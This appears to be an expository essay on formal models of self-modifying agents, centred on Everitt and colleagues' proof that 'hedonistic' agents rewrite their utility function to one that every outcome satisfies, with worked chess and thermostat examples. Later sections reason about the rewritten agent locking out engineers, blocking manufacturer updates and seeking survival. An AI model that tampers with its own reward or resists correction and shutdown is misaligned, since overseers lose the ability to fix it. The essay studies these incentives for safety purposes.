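# Why agents that judge futures by their future utility functions rewrite themselves

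## Agents that can change their own goals

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal, which most theories fix in advance. Self-modification occurs when one of the agent's own actions changes its goal or the rule it uses to choose later actions. A program with write access to its source code can do this directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) also mentions less direct routes, such as a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal and patches its own code, or a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Humans could in principle rewire their own brains, but current technology allows only crude changes.

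An agent that can change its own goals has to compare futures in which it holds different goals, so it needs a way to decide which goal to score them by. Everitt and colleagues, then at the Australian National University, proved in 2016 that if the agent scores each future by the goal it will hold in that future, its best move is to adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies. They had started from Steve Omohundro's 2008 claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still work towards it. When they formalised this argument, they found cases where it fails.

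The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites the paper among several that offer "conditional results", meaning results that hold only under stated assumptions. Most of the theorem's assumptions are in the definitions.

### The loop, the history and the policy

The model builds on the standard setup in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. At each time step $t$, the agent submits one action $a_t$ from a finite set, and the environment then returns one observation $e_t$ (called a "percept" in the papers). For a thermostat, the action is switching the heater on or off and the observation is a temperature reading. For a chess program, the action is a move and the observation is the board after the opponent's reply, so the opponent counts as part of the environment.

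The history is the full record of this exchange, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$. A thermostat's history after two steps might read "heater on, 17 degrees, heater on, 18 degrees". We write $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$ and $h_{1:t}$ for the history through step $t$. In this history-based setting, an observation may depend on something the agent did a thousand steps ago, whereas textbook reinforcement learning usually assumes that the current state of the world holds everything relevant to what comes next. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the history-based setting to extend AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general intelligent agent, from rewards to a much wider class of goals.

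A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action. "Heater on if the last reading was below 19 degrees" is a policy. Because the rule uses the whole history, it can include learning. Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms, keep updating what to do in each state, but Everitt and colleagues do not count either as self-modifying, because each follows one fixed rule for turning experience into action. Likewise, a chess program that gets better with practice hasn't modified itself in this sense unless it has also replaced the rule it follows.

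### Putting a number on a future

A utility function, $u$, gives each history a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is. The thermostat's might give 1 if the latest reading is within a degree of 20, and 0 otherwise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the observation includes a number called the reward, and the utility is the latest reward. In general, a utility function can also depend on the agent's actions, because histories include them. A designer could write one that gives 0 to any history in which the thermostat used a match to heat its thermometer.

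Utility arrives at every step, and the agent needs a single total. It gets one by shrinking later utilities with a discount factor, $\gamma$, a number strictly between 0 and 1:

$$u(h_{1:1}) + \gamma\, u(h_{1:2}) + \gamma^2 u(h_{1:3}) + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a utility of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step late and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps late. The discounted total cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here, and reaches it only if the utility is 1 at every step. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, give several reasons for discounting: limits on computation, growing uncertainty about the distant future, and the difficulty of comparing futures whose total utilities are infinite.

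The agent doesn't know which observations are coming. It has a belief, $\rho$, which assigns probabilities to the next observation given the history and the action. Averaging over those probabilities gives the value function, the expected discounted total of future utility. The value of taking action $a_t$ now and following policy $\pi$ afterwards is

$$Q^{\pi}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u(h_{1:t}) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_{1:t})\,\right], \qquad V^{\pi}(h_{<t}) = Q^{\pi}(h_{<t}\,\pi(h_{<t})).$$

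The value of an action is the utility expected from this step plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. $V^{\pi}$ is this value when $\pi$ also picks the current action. After every history, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest attainable value.

Suppose one action yields utility 1 now and nothing afterwards, while a second yields nothing now and 0.5 at every later step. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the second action is worth $0.9 \times 0.5/(1-0.9) = 4.5$, against 1 for the first. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the second is worth only 0.5, so the agent chooses the first.

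The formula contains one utility function and one policy. For an agent that cannot change itself, nothing more is needed.

### Actions with two parts

In the standard loop, the agent is separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who plays a video game. He acts on the game through a controller and observes it through a screen. Nothing in the game can alter him, so he can treat himself as an indivisible atom that never changes. Emmy, the paper's other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. She can improve herself, but she can also damage her original goals while trying.

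Everitt and colleagues do not attempt a full theory of Emmy. They keep Alexei's loop and put one door in it. In their utility self-modification model, every action is a pair:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; u_{t+1}).$$

The part with the check mark, $\check{a}_t$, is the world action, such as a chess move or the flick of a heater switch. The other part chooses the agent's utility function for the next step, so its subscript is one ahead. The designers supply $u_1$, and the agent chooses every utility function after that. It can keep its current goal by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$ at every step. A thermostat in this model might pair "heater on" with "keep aiming for 20 degrees", or "heater off" with "aim for whatever the temperature happens to be". From step $t+1$ on, it picks actions to suit the new function, so changing its goal also changes its behaviour. If only one utility function is available,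 the model reduces to the ordinary agent.

The paper also has a closely related model, in which the second half of the action chooses the next policy directly. Any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have picked, and 0 otherwise. Rewriting the goal can therefore produce any behaviour that rewriting the policy can. Unlike rewriting the policy, it can also change how the agent judges a future, and the 2016 result about goals that everything satisfies depends on that.

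Both models let the agent make any modification at any time, which deliberately overestimates what a real machine could do. The paper's main theorem describes a kind of agent that avoids harmful changes even though it can make any change, so this reassurance also applies to less capable agents, which can make fewer changes. Tětek and colleagues, who borrow the model, also treat unlimited self-modification as the worst case. They add that it may be more realistic than it looks, since an agent in a complex environment might, over a long enough time, turn a limited ability to modify itself into an almost unlimited one.

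This defence covers only proofs that an agent behaves well. Having fewer options cannot make a well-behaved agent worse, but a proof that some agent *will* install a particular utility function depends on the model's generous assumption that the function is available to it.

The model is simplified in two more ways. First, the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. Second, only the agent changes its utility function, so the model leaves out designers who notice the new goal and restore the old one.

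### Modification independence

An agent's history records its world actions, its choices of utility function, and its observations. Under the assumption of modification independence, if two histories differ only in the choices of utility function, every utility function gives them the same score, and the agent's belief gives the same probabilities for what comes next. For example, two thermostats might have switched their heaters at the same moments and read the same temperatures, though only one changed its goal at step 3. Every available utility function scores their histories equally, and both thermostats make the same predictions about the room if they take the same next world action.

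For the utility function, this rules out any bonus or penalty for self-modification itself. Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave out a penalty, though it is the obvious safeguard, because some modifications are useful. An agent might rewrite itself to compute faster while behaving in essentially the same way, and it may be hard to write a utility function that permits such rewrites and penalizes all others. Their reassuring theorem is also stronger because it holds without a penalty.

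The half of the assumption that concerns belief rules out any reaction by the world to the modification itself. For example, the rewrite uses no electricity, never crashes halfway, and never leads an engineer who reads the new source code to shut the agent down. The world may still react to what the changed agent does later, since its later world actions stay in the record. Everitt and colleagues call this half mainly technical, and reasonable so long as the agent's internals have some integrity. It is a fair idealisation for studying what an agent's scoring rule favours when nothing else interferes. A closely monitored system would violate it, because the rewrite alone could change what the agent observes next.

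### The chess player with a faulty interface

In the paper's running example, a generally intelligent agent interacts with a chess game only through text. It submits strings such as "Knight F3" and receives a description of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. The agent's initial utility function equals the latest reward, $u_1(h_{1:t}) = r_t$. The designer expects the agent to use its intelligence to find good moves.

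Because of a bug, the interface also accepts the command "setAgentUtility". With the argument "return 1", this command replaces the agent's utility function with one that outputs 1 for every history. The board, the opponent and the rewards stay the same, and only the rule that turns them into a score changes. In the model's notation, the agent has chosen $u_{t+1}(\cdot) = 1$. Every action has two parts, so the agent can do this and play Knight F3 in the same step.

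The value function above cannot determine whether the rewrite is worth making, because it has room for only one utility function and one policy, and after the rewrite there are two of each. To see how much the choice between them matters, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, good play earns an average reward of 0.6 per step, and arbitrary play earns 0.1. Without the rewrite, the agent expects $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. With the rewrite, it expects 10, the highest possible total, if it scores the future with "return 1".

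Under the original utility function, the total for that same future depends on how the agent will choose its later moves. If the agent assumes it will keep following its present policy, the rewrite makes no difference and the total is still 6. But an agent whose utility function is "return 1" has no reason to prefer a good move to a bad one. If it plays arbitrarily from the next step on, the total is 1.5, with 0.6 from the move already chosen and 0.9 from everything after it.

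So a planner that can modify itself has to settle which utility function scores the future, and whose policy it assumes will act there. Everitt and colleagues define three agents by their answers:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will hold at that step, and by that measure the rewrite always comes out on top.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function but plans as if its present policy will choose all later actions.
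- A realistic agent scores the future by its current utility function and foresees how self-modification will change its later actions.

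## The proof that a hedonistic agent rewrites its utility function

An ordinary value function applies one utility function, $u$, to every step. The hedonistic value function, as Everitt and colleagues define it, differs only in that $u$ carries a time index:

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_{t+1}(h_{1:t}) + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{1:t})\,\right], \qquad V^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{<t}) = Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{<t}\,\pi(h_{<t})).$$

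As in the ordinary version, an action's value is the expected utility of this step plus the discounted value of what follows. But now $u_{t+1}$, the agent's utility function after it acts, determines the utility of this step.

The $V$ on the right of the first equation is the same kind of quantity one step later, so we can replace it with its own definition. That gives the term $\gamma\, u_{t+2}(h_{1:t+1})$ and a new $V$, one step further on and multiplied by $\gamma^2$. Repeating the substitution without end leaves a discounted sum of utilities:

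$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h_{<t}a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})\right].$$

In this sum, $u_{k+1}$ scores step $k$. For an ignorant or a realistic agent, every term would contain $u_t$, the function the agent holds when it decides.

### The subscript that causes the trouble

The action at step $k$ is the pair $(\check{a}_k, u_{k+1})$, where $\check{a}_k$ is what the agent does and $u_{k+1}$ is the utility function that scores that step. The agent therefore chooses both what to do and how to score it, like a student who hands in a marking scheme along with the exam answers. It picks $u_{k+1}$ before the observation $e_k$ arrives, so the new function already scores the step at which the agent adopts it.

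The agent's current function, $u_t$, does not appear in the sum. At the first decision, $t = 1$, the first term contains $u_2$. The goal the designers supplied, $u_1$, can affect the value of an action only if the agent copies it forward, and the formula gives no extra value to copying it.

This is easy to overlook, because the hedonistic sum is identical to the ordinary one for any agent that cannot change its utility function, even if it can rewrite its policy. All the subscripts then refer to the same function. Designers who tested a hedonistic agent before it could change its utility function would therefore see a normal optimiser, and the defect would appear only after the agent gained that ability.

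### Theorem 14

Let $u'$ be the constant function that gives 1 for every history. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that, at every step, takes some fixed world action $\check{a}$ and installs $u'$. In Theorem 14, Everitt and colleagues prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$,

$$V^{\text{he},\pi}(h) \le V^{\text{he},\pi'}(h).$$

By the hedonistic measure, no policy scores higher than one that installs $u'$ at every step, whatever the history so far. The agent can combine this with any available world action. A chess agent that keeps installing $u'$ while submitting the same illegal move forever is therefore as optimal, by this measure, as one that keeps installing $u'$ and plays sensibly.

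The proof first finds a ceiling that no policy can exceed, and then shows that $\pi'$ reaches it.

**The ceiling.** Every utility function in the model gives a number between 0 and 1. The term for step $k$ is therefore at most $\gamma^{k-t}$, and the whole sum is at most

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The equality holds because multiplying the sum on the left, $S$, by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its leading 1. So $\gamma S = S - 1$, and therefore $S = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The bound holds for every possible sequence of observations, so it also holds for the average over them.

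Under $\pi'$, the functions $u_{t+1}, u_{t+2}, u_{t+3}, \ldots$ are all $u'$, so each step scores exactly 1 whatever the agent does in the world or observes. The total is therefore exactly $1/(1-\gamma)$ on every sequence of observations. Its average is the same, so $\pi'$ reaches the maximum.

The history before step $t$ makes no difference, because the sum counts only the steps from $t$ onwards and the agent chooses all the functions that score them. A chess agent in a lost position can reach the ceiling as surely as one that hasn't moved yet. This completes the proof.

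The argument does not depend on what the agent believes about its environment. Most good long-term plans require accurate predictions, so a chess agent with a poor model of its opponent will choose poor moves. But it could be wrong about the opponent, the rules of chess and much else and still calculate the value of $\pi'$ correctly. It only needs to know what the command "return 1" does to its own utility function, and it knows this by assumption.

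Theorem 14 shows that $\pi'$ is optimal, but other policies could be equally good. A different utility function would do as well as $u'$ if it assigned 1 to every history that could follow.

The definition uses the same $\pi$ for all later steps, even though an agent that has changed its goal will go on to follow a different policy. Everitt and colleagues point out that replacing $V^{\text{he},\pi}$ with $V^{\text{he},\pi_{t+1}}$ in the first equation would make the agent take its changed behaviour into account, and that an equivalent theorem holds for this version. Foresight does not help because the changed agent can reach the same maximum value from any situation, even if it plays terrible chess, since its own later utility functions score its play.

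### What the rewrite is worth to the chess player

Suppose the chess agent with the faulty interface can earn an expected utility of 0.5 per step by playing well against its opponent, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. The recursive form of the value function makes the agent's options easy to compare.

If the agent always keeps its original goal, it gets 0.5 at each step and the value $V$ of its position stays the same. So $V = 0.5 + 0.9V$, which gives $V = 5$. If it installs "return 1" now and keeps it, it gets 1 at each step, so $V = 1 + 0.9V$ and $V = 10$.

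It could also play one more good move under the old goal and rewrite itself at the next step. That brings 0.5 now, followed by a situation worth 10 at a discount of one step:

$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5.$$

For each step that the agent waits before rewriting its utility function, it expects 0.5 points instead of 1. A delay of $n$ steps gives $5 + 5 \times 0.9^n$ in total, which is 9.05 for two steps and about 6.74 for ten. The total falls towards 5 as the delay grows, so the agent has no reason to finish the game first.

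A more impatient agent ranks the options in the same order. With $\gamma = 0.5$, keeping the goal is worth 1, rewriting now is worth 2, and rewriting one step later is worth 1.5. Discounting matters when an agent has to give up something now for a gain later. In this model, the agent gives up nothing by rewriting and scores higher from that step on, so no discount factor can make the rewrite unattractive.

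### Why the agent is not making a mistake

The rewrite is correct by the measure that the agent maximises. The agent predicts that it will later give every position a score of 1, and this prediction is true. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent that makes this change has "self-deluded", but their proof doesn't require any false beliefs, and the agent may know exactly how many games it is about to lose.

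Omohundro's argument for goal preservation does not apply to a hedonistic agent. The agent can accept that keeping its current goal would make that goal more likely to be achieved and still install "return 1", because the sum it maximizes has no term for whether the current goal is achieved later. Omohundro's conclusion requires the further premise that the agent judges the future by its current goal.

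An agent whose goal is to win at chess can rationally choose to stop caring about chess, because it picks its actions by their hedonistic value. The rewrite is a poor choice judged by $u_t$, but $u_t is only the utility function that the agent happens to hold at the time. We normally have no need to separate an agent's utility function from the quantity it maximises, because for an agent with a fixed goal that quantity is just the expected discounted total of its utility. Once the goal can change, "what the agent wants" could refer to either, and the best action depends on which one is meant.

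### Why it is bad for the designers

The designers wanted chess. To measure what they get, Everitt and colleagues define an agent's performance as the expected discounted total of utility under the original function:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\left[\,\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, u_1(h_{1:k})\right].$$

Every term here uses $u_1$, so the agent cannot change the scoring by changing its own goal. The label "re", for "realistic", means that the expectation is based on what the agent would actually do, including after a rewrite. The definition assumes that $u_1$ captures what the designers want. This is a strong assumption for a real system, but it separates harm caused by self-modification from harm caused by a badly chosen goal.

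Suppose that arbitrary play earns 0.1 per step and that illegal moves earn nothing. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 again, the agent's measure and the designers' measure rank its plans very differently:

| Plan | Hedonistic value | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal and play well | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite now and go on playing well | 10 | 5 |
| Rewrite now and play arbitrarily | 10 | 1 |
| Rewrite now and submit only illegal moves | 10 | 0 |
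| Play one good move, then rewrite and play arbitrarily | 9.5 | 1.4 |

All three plans that begin with a rewrite have a hedonistic value of 10, though their performance ranges from 0 to 5. An agent that maximises hedonistic value therefore has no reason to prefer one over another. It might still play well, but only by luck or habit.

Everitt and colleagues require that every policy that maximises the value function, not just some of them, produce the behaviour the designers want, because highly intelligent agents may find unexpected ways to maximise whatever they are given. The hedonistic value function fails this test because one of its optimal policies submits nonsense forever. The proof works for any world actions, including the worst available, so they conclude that an optimal hedonistic policy can perform arbitrarily badly.

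*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about human override of AI systems, summarises the 2016 result as "danger shown" for the hedonistic design. This summary is fair, but it combines two steps. Theorem 14 concerns only the agent's own measure, and it would hold even if every rewritten agent played perfect chess. The danger comes from the ties in the table, which leave the agent's later behaviour unconstrained.

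### Why "hedonistic"

In ethics, hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Everitt and colleagues chose the name "hedonistic" because these agents want, at every future step, to evaluate their situation at that step as having high utility.

Humans would face the same issue with a drug that made them content with whatever happened to them. A parent who, like the hedonistic agent, cared only about how satisfied they would feel at each later moment would take it, even knowing that they would then neglect their children. A parent who judged the future by what they care about now would refuse, even if they knew how little the neglect would bother them afterwards. The term "hedonistic" doesn't imply that an artificial agent feels anything, since only the number $u_{k+1}(h_{1:k})$ plays the role of pleasure here.

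### The connection to reinforcement learning

Everitt and colleagues argue that designers may build an agent with this defect without meaning to, because an agent constructed to optimise the utility it receives at each time step, "as in RL", has the incentive described by Theorem 14. They say designers should take most care to avoid hedonistic agents, and note that many general AI systems are based on reinforcement learning and value functions.

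A reinforcement learning agent usually tries to maximize the total reward it receives. A program computes those rewards, and if that program can change, the reward at step $k$ comes from the version in place at step $k$. The total then resembles the hedonistic sum, where each term uses the utility function the agent has at that step. The comparison holds only if the reward program serves as the agent's utility function and the agent can change it.

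Two of the original authors, Everitt and Hutter, later studied this case directly with colleagues in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They write the reward at time $t$ as $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ is the settings of the reward program. In their running example, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each $+1$ or $-1$, set the value of a diamond and a rock in that area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the program starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping onto the square that controls it.

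An optimal standard reinforcement learning agent sets both values to $+1$ and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. With those settings, one diamond and one rock in the goal area give a reward of 2, while under the intended settings they give $1 - 1 = 0$. The agent can't install "return 1" here because the two settings allow only four reward functions. It picks the one that is easiest to satisfy, but it still has to collect objects to get reward. The incentive to switch to an easier goal therefore exists even when the agent can't choose a goal that everything satisfies. This is a calculation of the best policy in a toy world, so it doesn't show how readily a system would find that policy in training.

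The 2019 paper makes a more cautious general claim than Theorem 14, that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have a reason to tamper with its reward function. The paper gives one exception, a reward function that already assigns the maximum reward to every state. The chess agent is in that position once it has installed "return 1", and no further change of goal could raise its score.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes much the same case without the mathematics. An AI that controls its own reward could receive the maximum at every time step, whereas before it received a high reward only when it satisfied a human request. This corresponds to the second half of the proof. The paper calls tampering "a uniquely rational solution" for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. "Uniquely" is stronger than Theorem 14, which allows ties. The condition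 about taking reward maximisation seriously is important because the same passage allows that a simple reinforcement learning agent may merely associate high rewards with actions that satisfy human goals. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, which would have learned what to do without ever comparing futures by the reward they contain.

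## When the rewrite pays and what the agent does afterwards

Theorem 14 assumes that the function "return 1" is always available, that installing it carries no penalty, and that no utility function can assign a step a value above 1. Everitt and colleagues do not work out what a hedonistic agent does when one of these assumptions fails. The calculations below are mine, but each follows in a line or two from their definition of hedonistic value. The calculations use the earlier chess player, which can earn 0.5 per step by playing well and has a discount factor of 0.9.

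### Goals that the agent already satisfies

Theorem 14 allows ties between rewriting and keeping the present goal. An agent gains nothing from a rewrite if it can already get a utility of 1 at every step under its present goal. For example, a thermostat whose utility function gives 1 whenever its latest action was "heater on" can keep that goal and leave the heater on forever.

Few goals put an agent in the thermostat's position, because the agent must be able to satisfy the goal by its own actions, whatever it then observes. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent assigns every possible observation a probability above zero. The chess player therefore always allows some chance that its next reward will be 0, so its expected utility under the original goal is below 1 at every step, however well it plays.

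The gain can still be very small. An agent that earns 0.99 per step has a value of 9.9 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it rewrites. A perfect maximiser would rewrite for the extra 0.1, but it would keep its goal if rewriting itself reduced the value by more than 0.1.

### When "return 1" is unavailable

Suppose the agent can choose between only two utility functions, and that it can attain 0.5 per step under one and 0.8 under the other. Keeping them forever is worth 5 and 8 respectively. An agent that starts with the harder goal switches to the easier one, and an agent that starts with the easier goal keeps it. Someone who saw only the second agent might conclude that it protects its goals, but it would switch as soon as an even easier goal became available.

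"Return 1" is the best choice whatever the agent believes about its opponent, but to choose the easier of two ordinary goals, the agent now has to rely on beliefs about the world that could be wrong.

The agent may also do better by switching back and forth between utility functions. For example, a thermostat with a broken heater might sit in a room that the weather keeps above 20 degrees half the time. One available function gives 1 when the reading is above 20, and the other gives 1 when it is not. If the thermostat keeps either function permanently, it averages 0.5 per step. But it installs a function before each reading arrives, so if it can predict the reading correctly nine times in ten, it can install the matching function and average 0.9. This raises its hedonistic value from 5 to 9, even though it controls nothing in the room.

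A rewrite can raise the agent's hedonistic value even when it doesn't change behaviour. Replacing $u$ with $(1+u)/2$ preserves the ranking of all futures, so an ordinary agent would act identically under either function. The chess player's 0.5 per step becomes 0.75, and its hedonistic value rises from 5 to 7.5. If this were the only alternative to the original goal, the rewrite would do the designers no harm.

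### Utilities with no upper limit

If utility functions could return any number, the agent could install "return 1", "return 2", "return 3" and so on. The constant function $n$ is worth $n/(1-\gamma)$, or $10n$ for the chess player, so the next one up is worth 10 more. There is then no best rewrite, and the agent cannot follow a rule that requires an optimal action.

This does not protect the original goal, because keeping it is worth 5 and every constant function on the list is worth more. But we can't predict which one the agent will install. The same difficulty arises if there is an upper limit that no available function reaches, as with the constants 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. On a physical computer there would again be a maximum, because a finite memory can store only finitely many different numbers.

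### When rewriting has a cost

Now suppose that "return 1" is available but the agent has to work for $c$ steps to install it, and earns zero utility during that time. From then on, it earns 1 per step. The rewrite is worth $\gamma^c/(1-\gamma)$, and keeping a goal that yields $v$ per step is worth $v/(1-\gamma)$. The rewrite therefore pays exactly when

$$\gamma^c > v.$$

For the chess player, $0.9^6$ is about 0.53 and $0.9^7$ is about 0.48. It would accept six steps of delay but not seven. The answer changes a good deal with the agent's patience and with how well it is doing:

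| Utility per step under the old goal | Longest delay worth accepting, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Longest delay worth accepting, $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 steps | 22 steps |
| 0.5 | 6 steps | 68 steps |
| 0.1 | 21 steps | 229 steps |

An agent that does badly at its task has more reason to rewrite itself than one that does well. The discount factor made no difference when the agent could rewrite itself without losing any utility, but it can determine the decision when rewriting means giving some up.

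This gives some support to proposals for agents with short planning horizons. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) discusses myopia as one way to stop agents from interfering with their own reward, and raises concerns about this approach. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a 2022 article in The Conversation about the same research, raises the possibility of banning agents that plan over the long term. But by the formula above, impatience deters only rewrites that take time to prepare. The chess player needs only a single command, so it would submit it at any discount factor.

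The rewrite can also be risky. Suppose that at each step after the rewrite, engineers notice it and switch the agent off with probability $p$, and that the agent assigns zero utility to everything after that. This violates modification independence, since the world reacts to the rewrite. The rewrite is then worth $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$, which falls to 5, the value of keeping the original goal, when $p$ is one in nine. If $p$ is higher than that, the chess player does better to keep its original goal.

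### What foresight requires of the next agent

The version of Theorem 14 for an agent that foresees its changed policy holds if the rewritten agent is hedonistic too. The rewritten agent then keeps "return 1" or replaces it with a utility function that gives equally high values, so the agent that makes the first rewrite can count on the full 10.

The result is less certain if the rewritten agent judges the future by the function it now holds. The function "return 1" assigns every future the same value, including futures in which the agent later installs "return 0" or restores the chess goal. Everitt and colleagues let agents break ties arbitrarily, so the agent might do either.

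A hedonistic agent that foresaw this would value the rewrite at $1 + 9s$, where 1 is the value of the current step and $s$ is the value per step that its successor's choices then yield. This exceeds 5 only if $s$ is above 4/9. The rewrite would be worth 5.5 if the successor restored the chess goal and played well, and 1 if the successor installed "return 0" and kept it.

The first agent can't solve this by installing a function that rewards its successor for keeping that function. Modification independence rules out such functions, because their scores would depend on which function the agent has installed. The foresighted version of the theorem therefore requires a successor that also scores futures hedonistically, or at least one that leaves its utility function alone when it has no reason to change it.

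### An objective that never changes

A hedonistic agent follows the same scoring rule before and after every rewrite, and we can write this rule as a utility function of its own:

$$w(h_{1:k}) = u_{k+1}(\check{h}_{1:k}).$$

Here $h_{1:k}$ is the full history, including the record of which functions the agent installed, and the check mark removes that record. The function $u$ may change at every step, but $w$ is fixed, so a hedonistic agent is an ordinary agent with utility function $w$. Its permanent goal is to satisfy whatever function it holds at the time.

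This goal breaks modification independence. Suppose two chess agents have made the same moves and just received the same reward of 0.5, but one installed "return 1" with its last move. Under $w$, the latest step is worth 0.5 to one agent and 1 to the other, although the same things happened on the board. Everitt and colleagues exclude this kind of dependence from the functions an agent can install, but the hedonistic value function reintroduces it.

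*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three assumptions behind the formal argument for goal preservation: the agent evaluates the future by its current utility function, it can predict how self-modification will affect its policy, and the function does not endorse self-modification. If we take the chess goal to be the agent's utility function, a hedonistic agent violates the first assumption. If we take $w$ to be its utility function, the agent satisfies the first assumption but violates the third, because $w$ endorses self-modification. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour, but the second makes it easier to see that the agent would give up any particular goal for an easier one and would resist a change to $w$, for the reason Omohundro gave.

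The agent also has a reason to defend "return 1". At the end of the paper's chess example, the agent only has to make sure that nobody restores its old utility function, though the formal model leaves out such interference. If the designers restored the chess goal but left the bug in place, the agent would lose nothing, because its next action would reinstall "return 1" in time to score that same step. But if the designers also repaired the interface, the value of the agent's future would fall from 10 to 5.

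The agent loses no utility by preventing the repair, because "return 1" gives 1 to a step spent locking out the engineers just as it does to a step spent on chess. An agent that still cared about chess would have to weigh the danger of a repair against the games it would miss. The rewritten agent has no other use for its time, so even a one-in-a-million chance of a repair is enough reason to prevent it.

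A similar conflict could arise over routine maintenance. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent designs its own update, which installs a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. The manufacturer's next update could undo this, so the agent would have a reason to block it.

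### An agent that judges by "return 1" alone

An agent behaves differently if the rewrite also replaces the standard by which it plans. Suppose that after installing "return 1", it scores every future by that function and has no other objective like $w$. Its future is then worth 10 whether or not the engineers repair it. It has no reason to resist or help them, so what it does depends on how its program breaks ties.

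This indifference is harder to upset than the kind designers might try to build. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a scheme that makes an AI system indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same reward for shutting down as it would have expected from staying on. A small gain or loss can then decide what the system does. If avoiding the shutdown button would slightly reduce its reward, it lets people press the button, but if it can put the button's hardware to better use, it has a reason to get rid of the button. Small gains and losses matter to that system because it still has other goals, whereas under "return 1" they don't change the score.

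The only thing that could still matter to such an agent is whether the scoring continues.

### Whether the agent seeks survival

Everitt and colleagues write that, in the worst outcome of a hedonistic rewrite, the agent cares only about surviving so that it can keep enjoying its "deluded rewards". They call this a survival agent and compare it to computer viruses, which are very simple but can be hard to stop. In a more benign outcome they also consider possible, the agent doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open exactly when each outcome occurs.

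Whether the agent has a motive to survive depends on how it scores the time after a shutdown. In the model, the history never ends, because the environment always supplies another observation. If shutdown only made all later observations blank, "return 1" would still give those steps 1, and the agent would value being off as much as being on. To get a survival motive, we have to add the assumption that the agent's score stops accumulating at shutdown.

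In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show how sensitive the motive is to this assumption. They define death as the point at which an agent stops receiving observations, and prove that an agent that maximises total reward treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero is the worst possible result, so an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can expect anything better. If all rewards are negative, the same agent seeks death. Adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change what an agent does, but here it can, because the value of death stays at zero while the other rewards change.

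We can apply this to an agent that has installed the highest constant function available, with $\gamma$ at 0.9:

| How the agent scores its future | Value of staying on | Value of immediate shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities from 0 to 1, zero after shutdown | 10 | 0 |
| Utilities from 0 to 1, "return 1" still counts after shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Utilities from −1 to 0, zero after shutdown | 0 | 0 |

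The agent has a reason to survive only in the top row. In the bottom row, the best constant function is "return 0", so rewriting itself and shutting down are equally good, and both are better than keeping a goal that yields −0.5 per step.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau argued that a reward-seeking agent can be equivalent to a survival agent. Their reward-seeking agent keeps its goal but uses a "delusion box" to replace the reward it observes with 1. The environment can change the agent's code, but in the case they analyse, the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that repeats one action forever and sets its own reward to 0. The agent therefore receives 1 at exactly those steps where its original code is intact. They define a survival agent as one whose utility is 1 at those same steps, so the same behaviour is best for both.

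The proof works because the simpleton that replaces the agent earns nothing. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the agent would lose nothing by turning into it. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent can falsify its reward and still see the rest of the world, which it must see to avoid danger. An agent that rewrites its utility function meets this condition because the rewrite doesn't alter its observations. If its score ends at shutdown, it can protect itself at least as well as their agent can.

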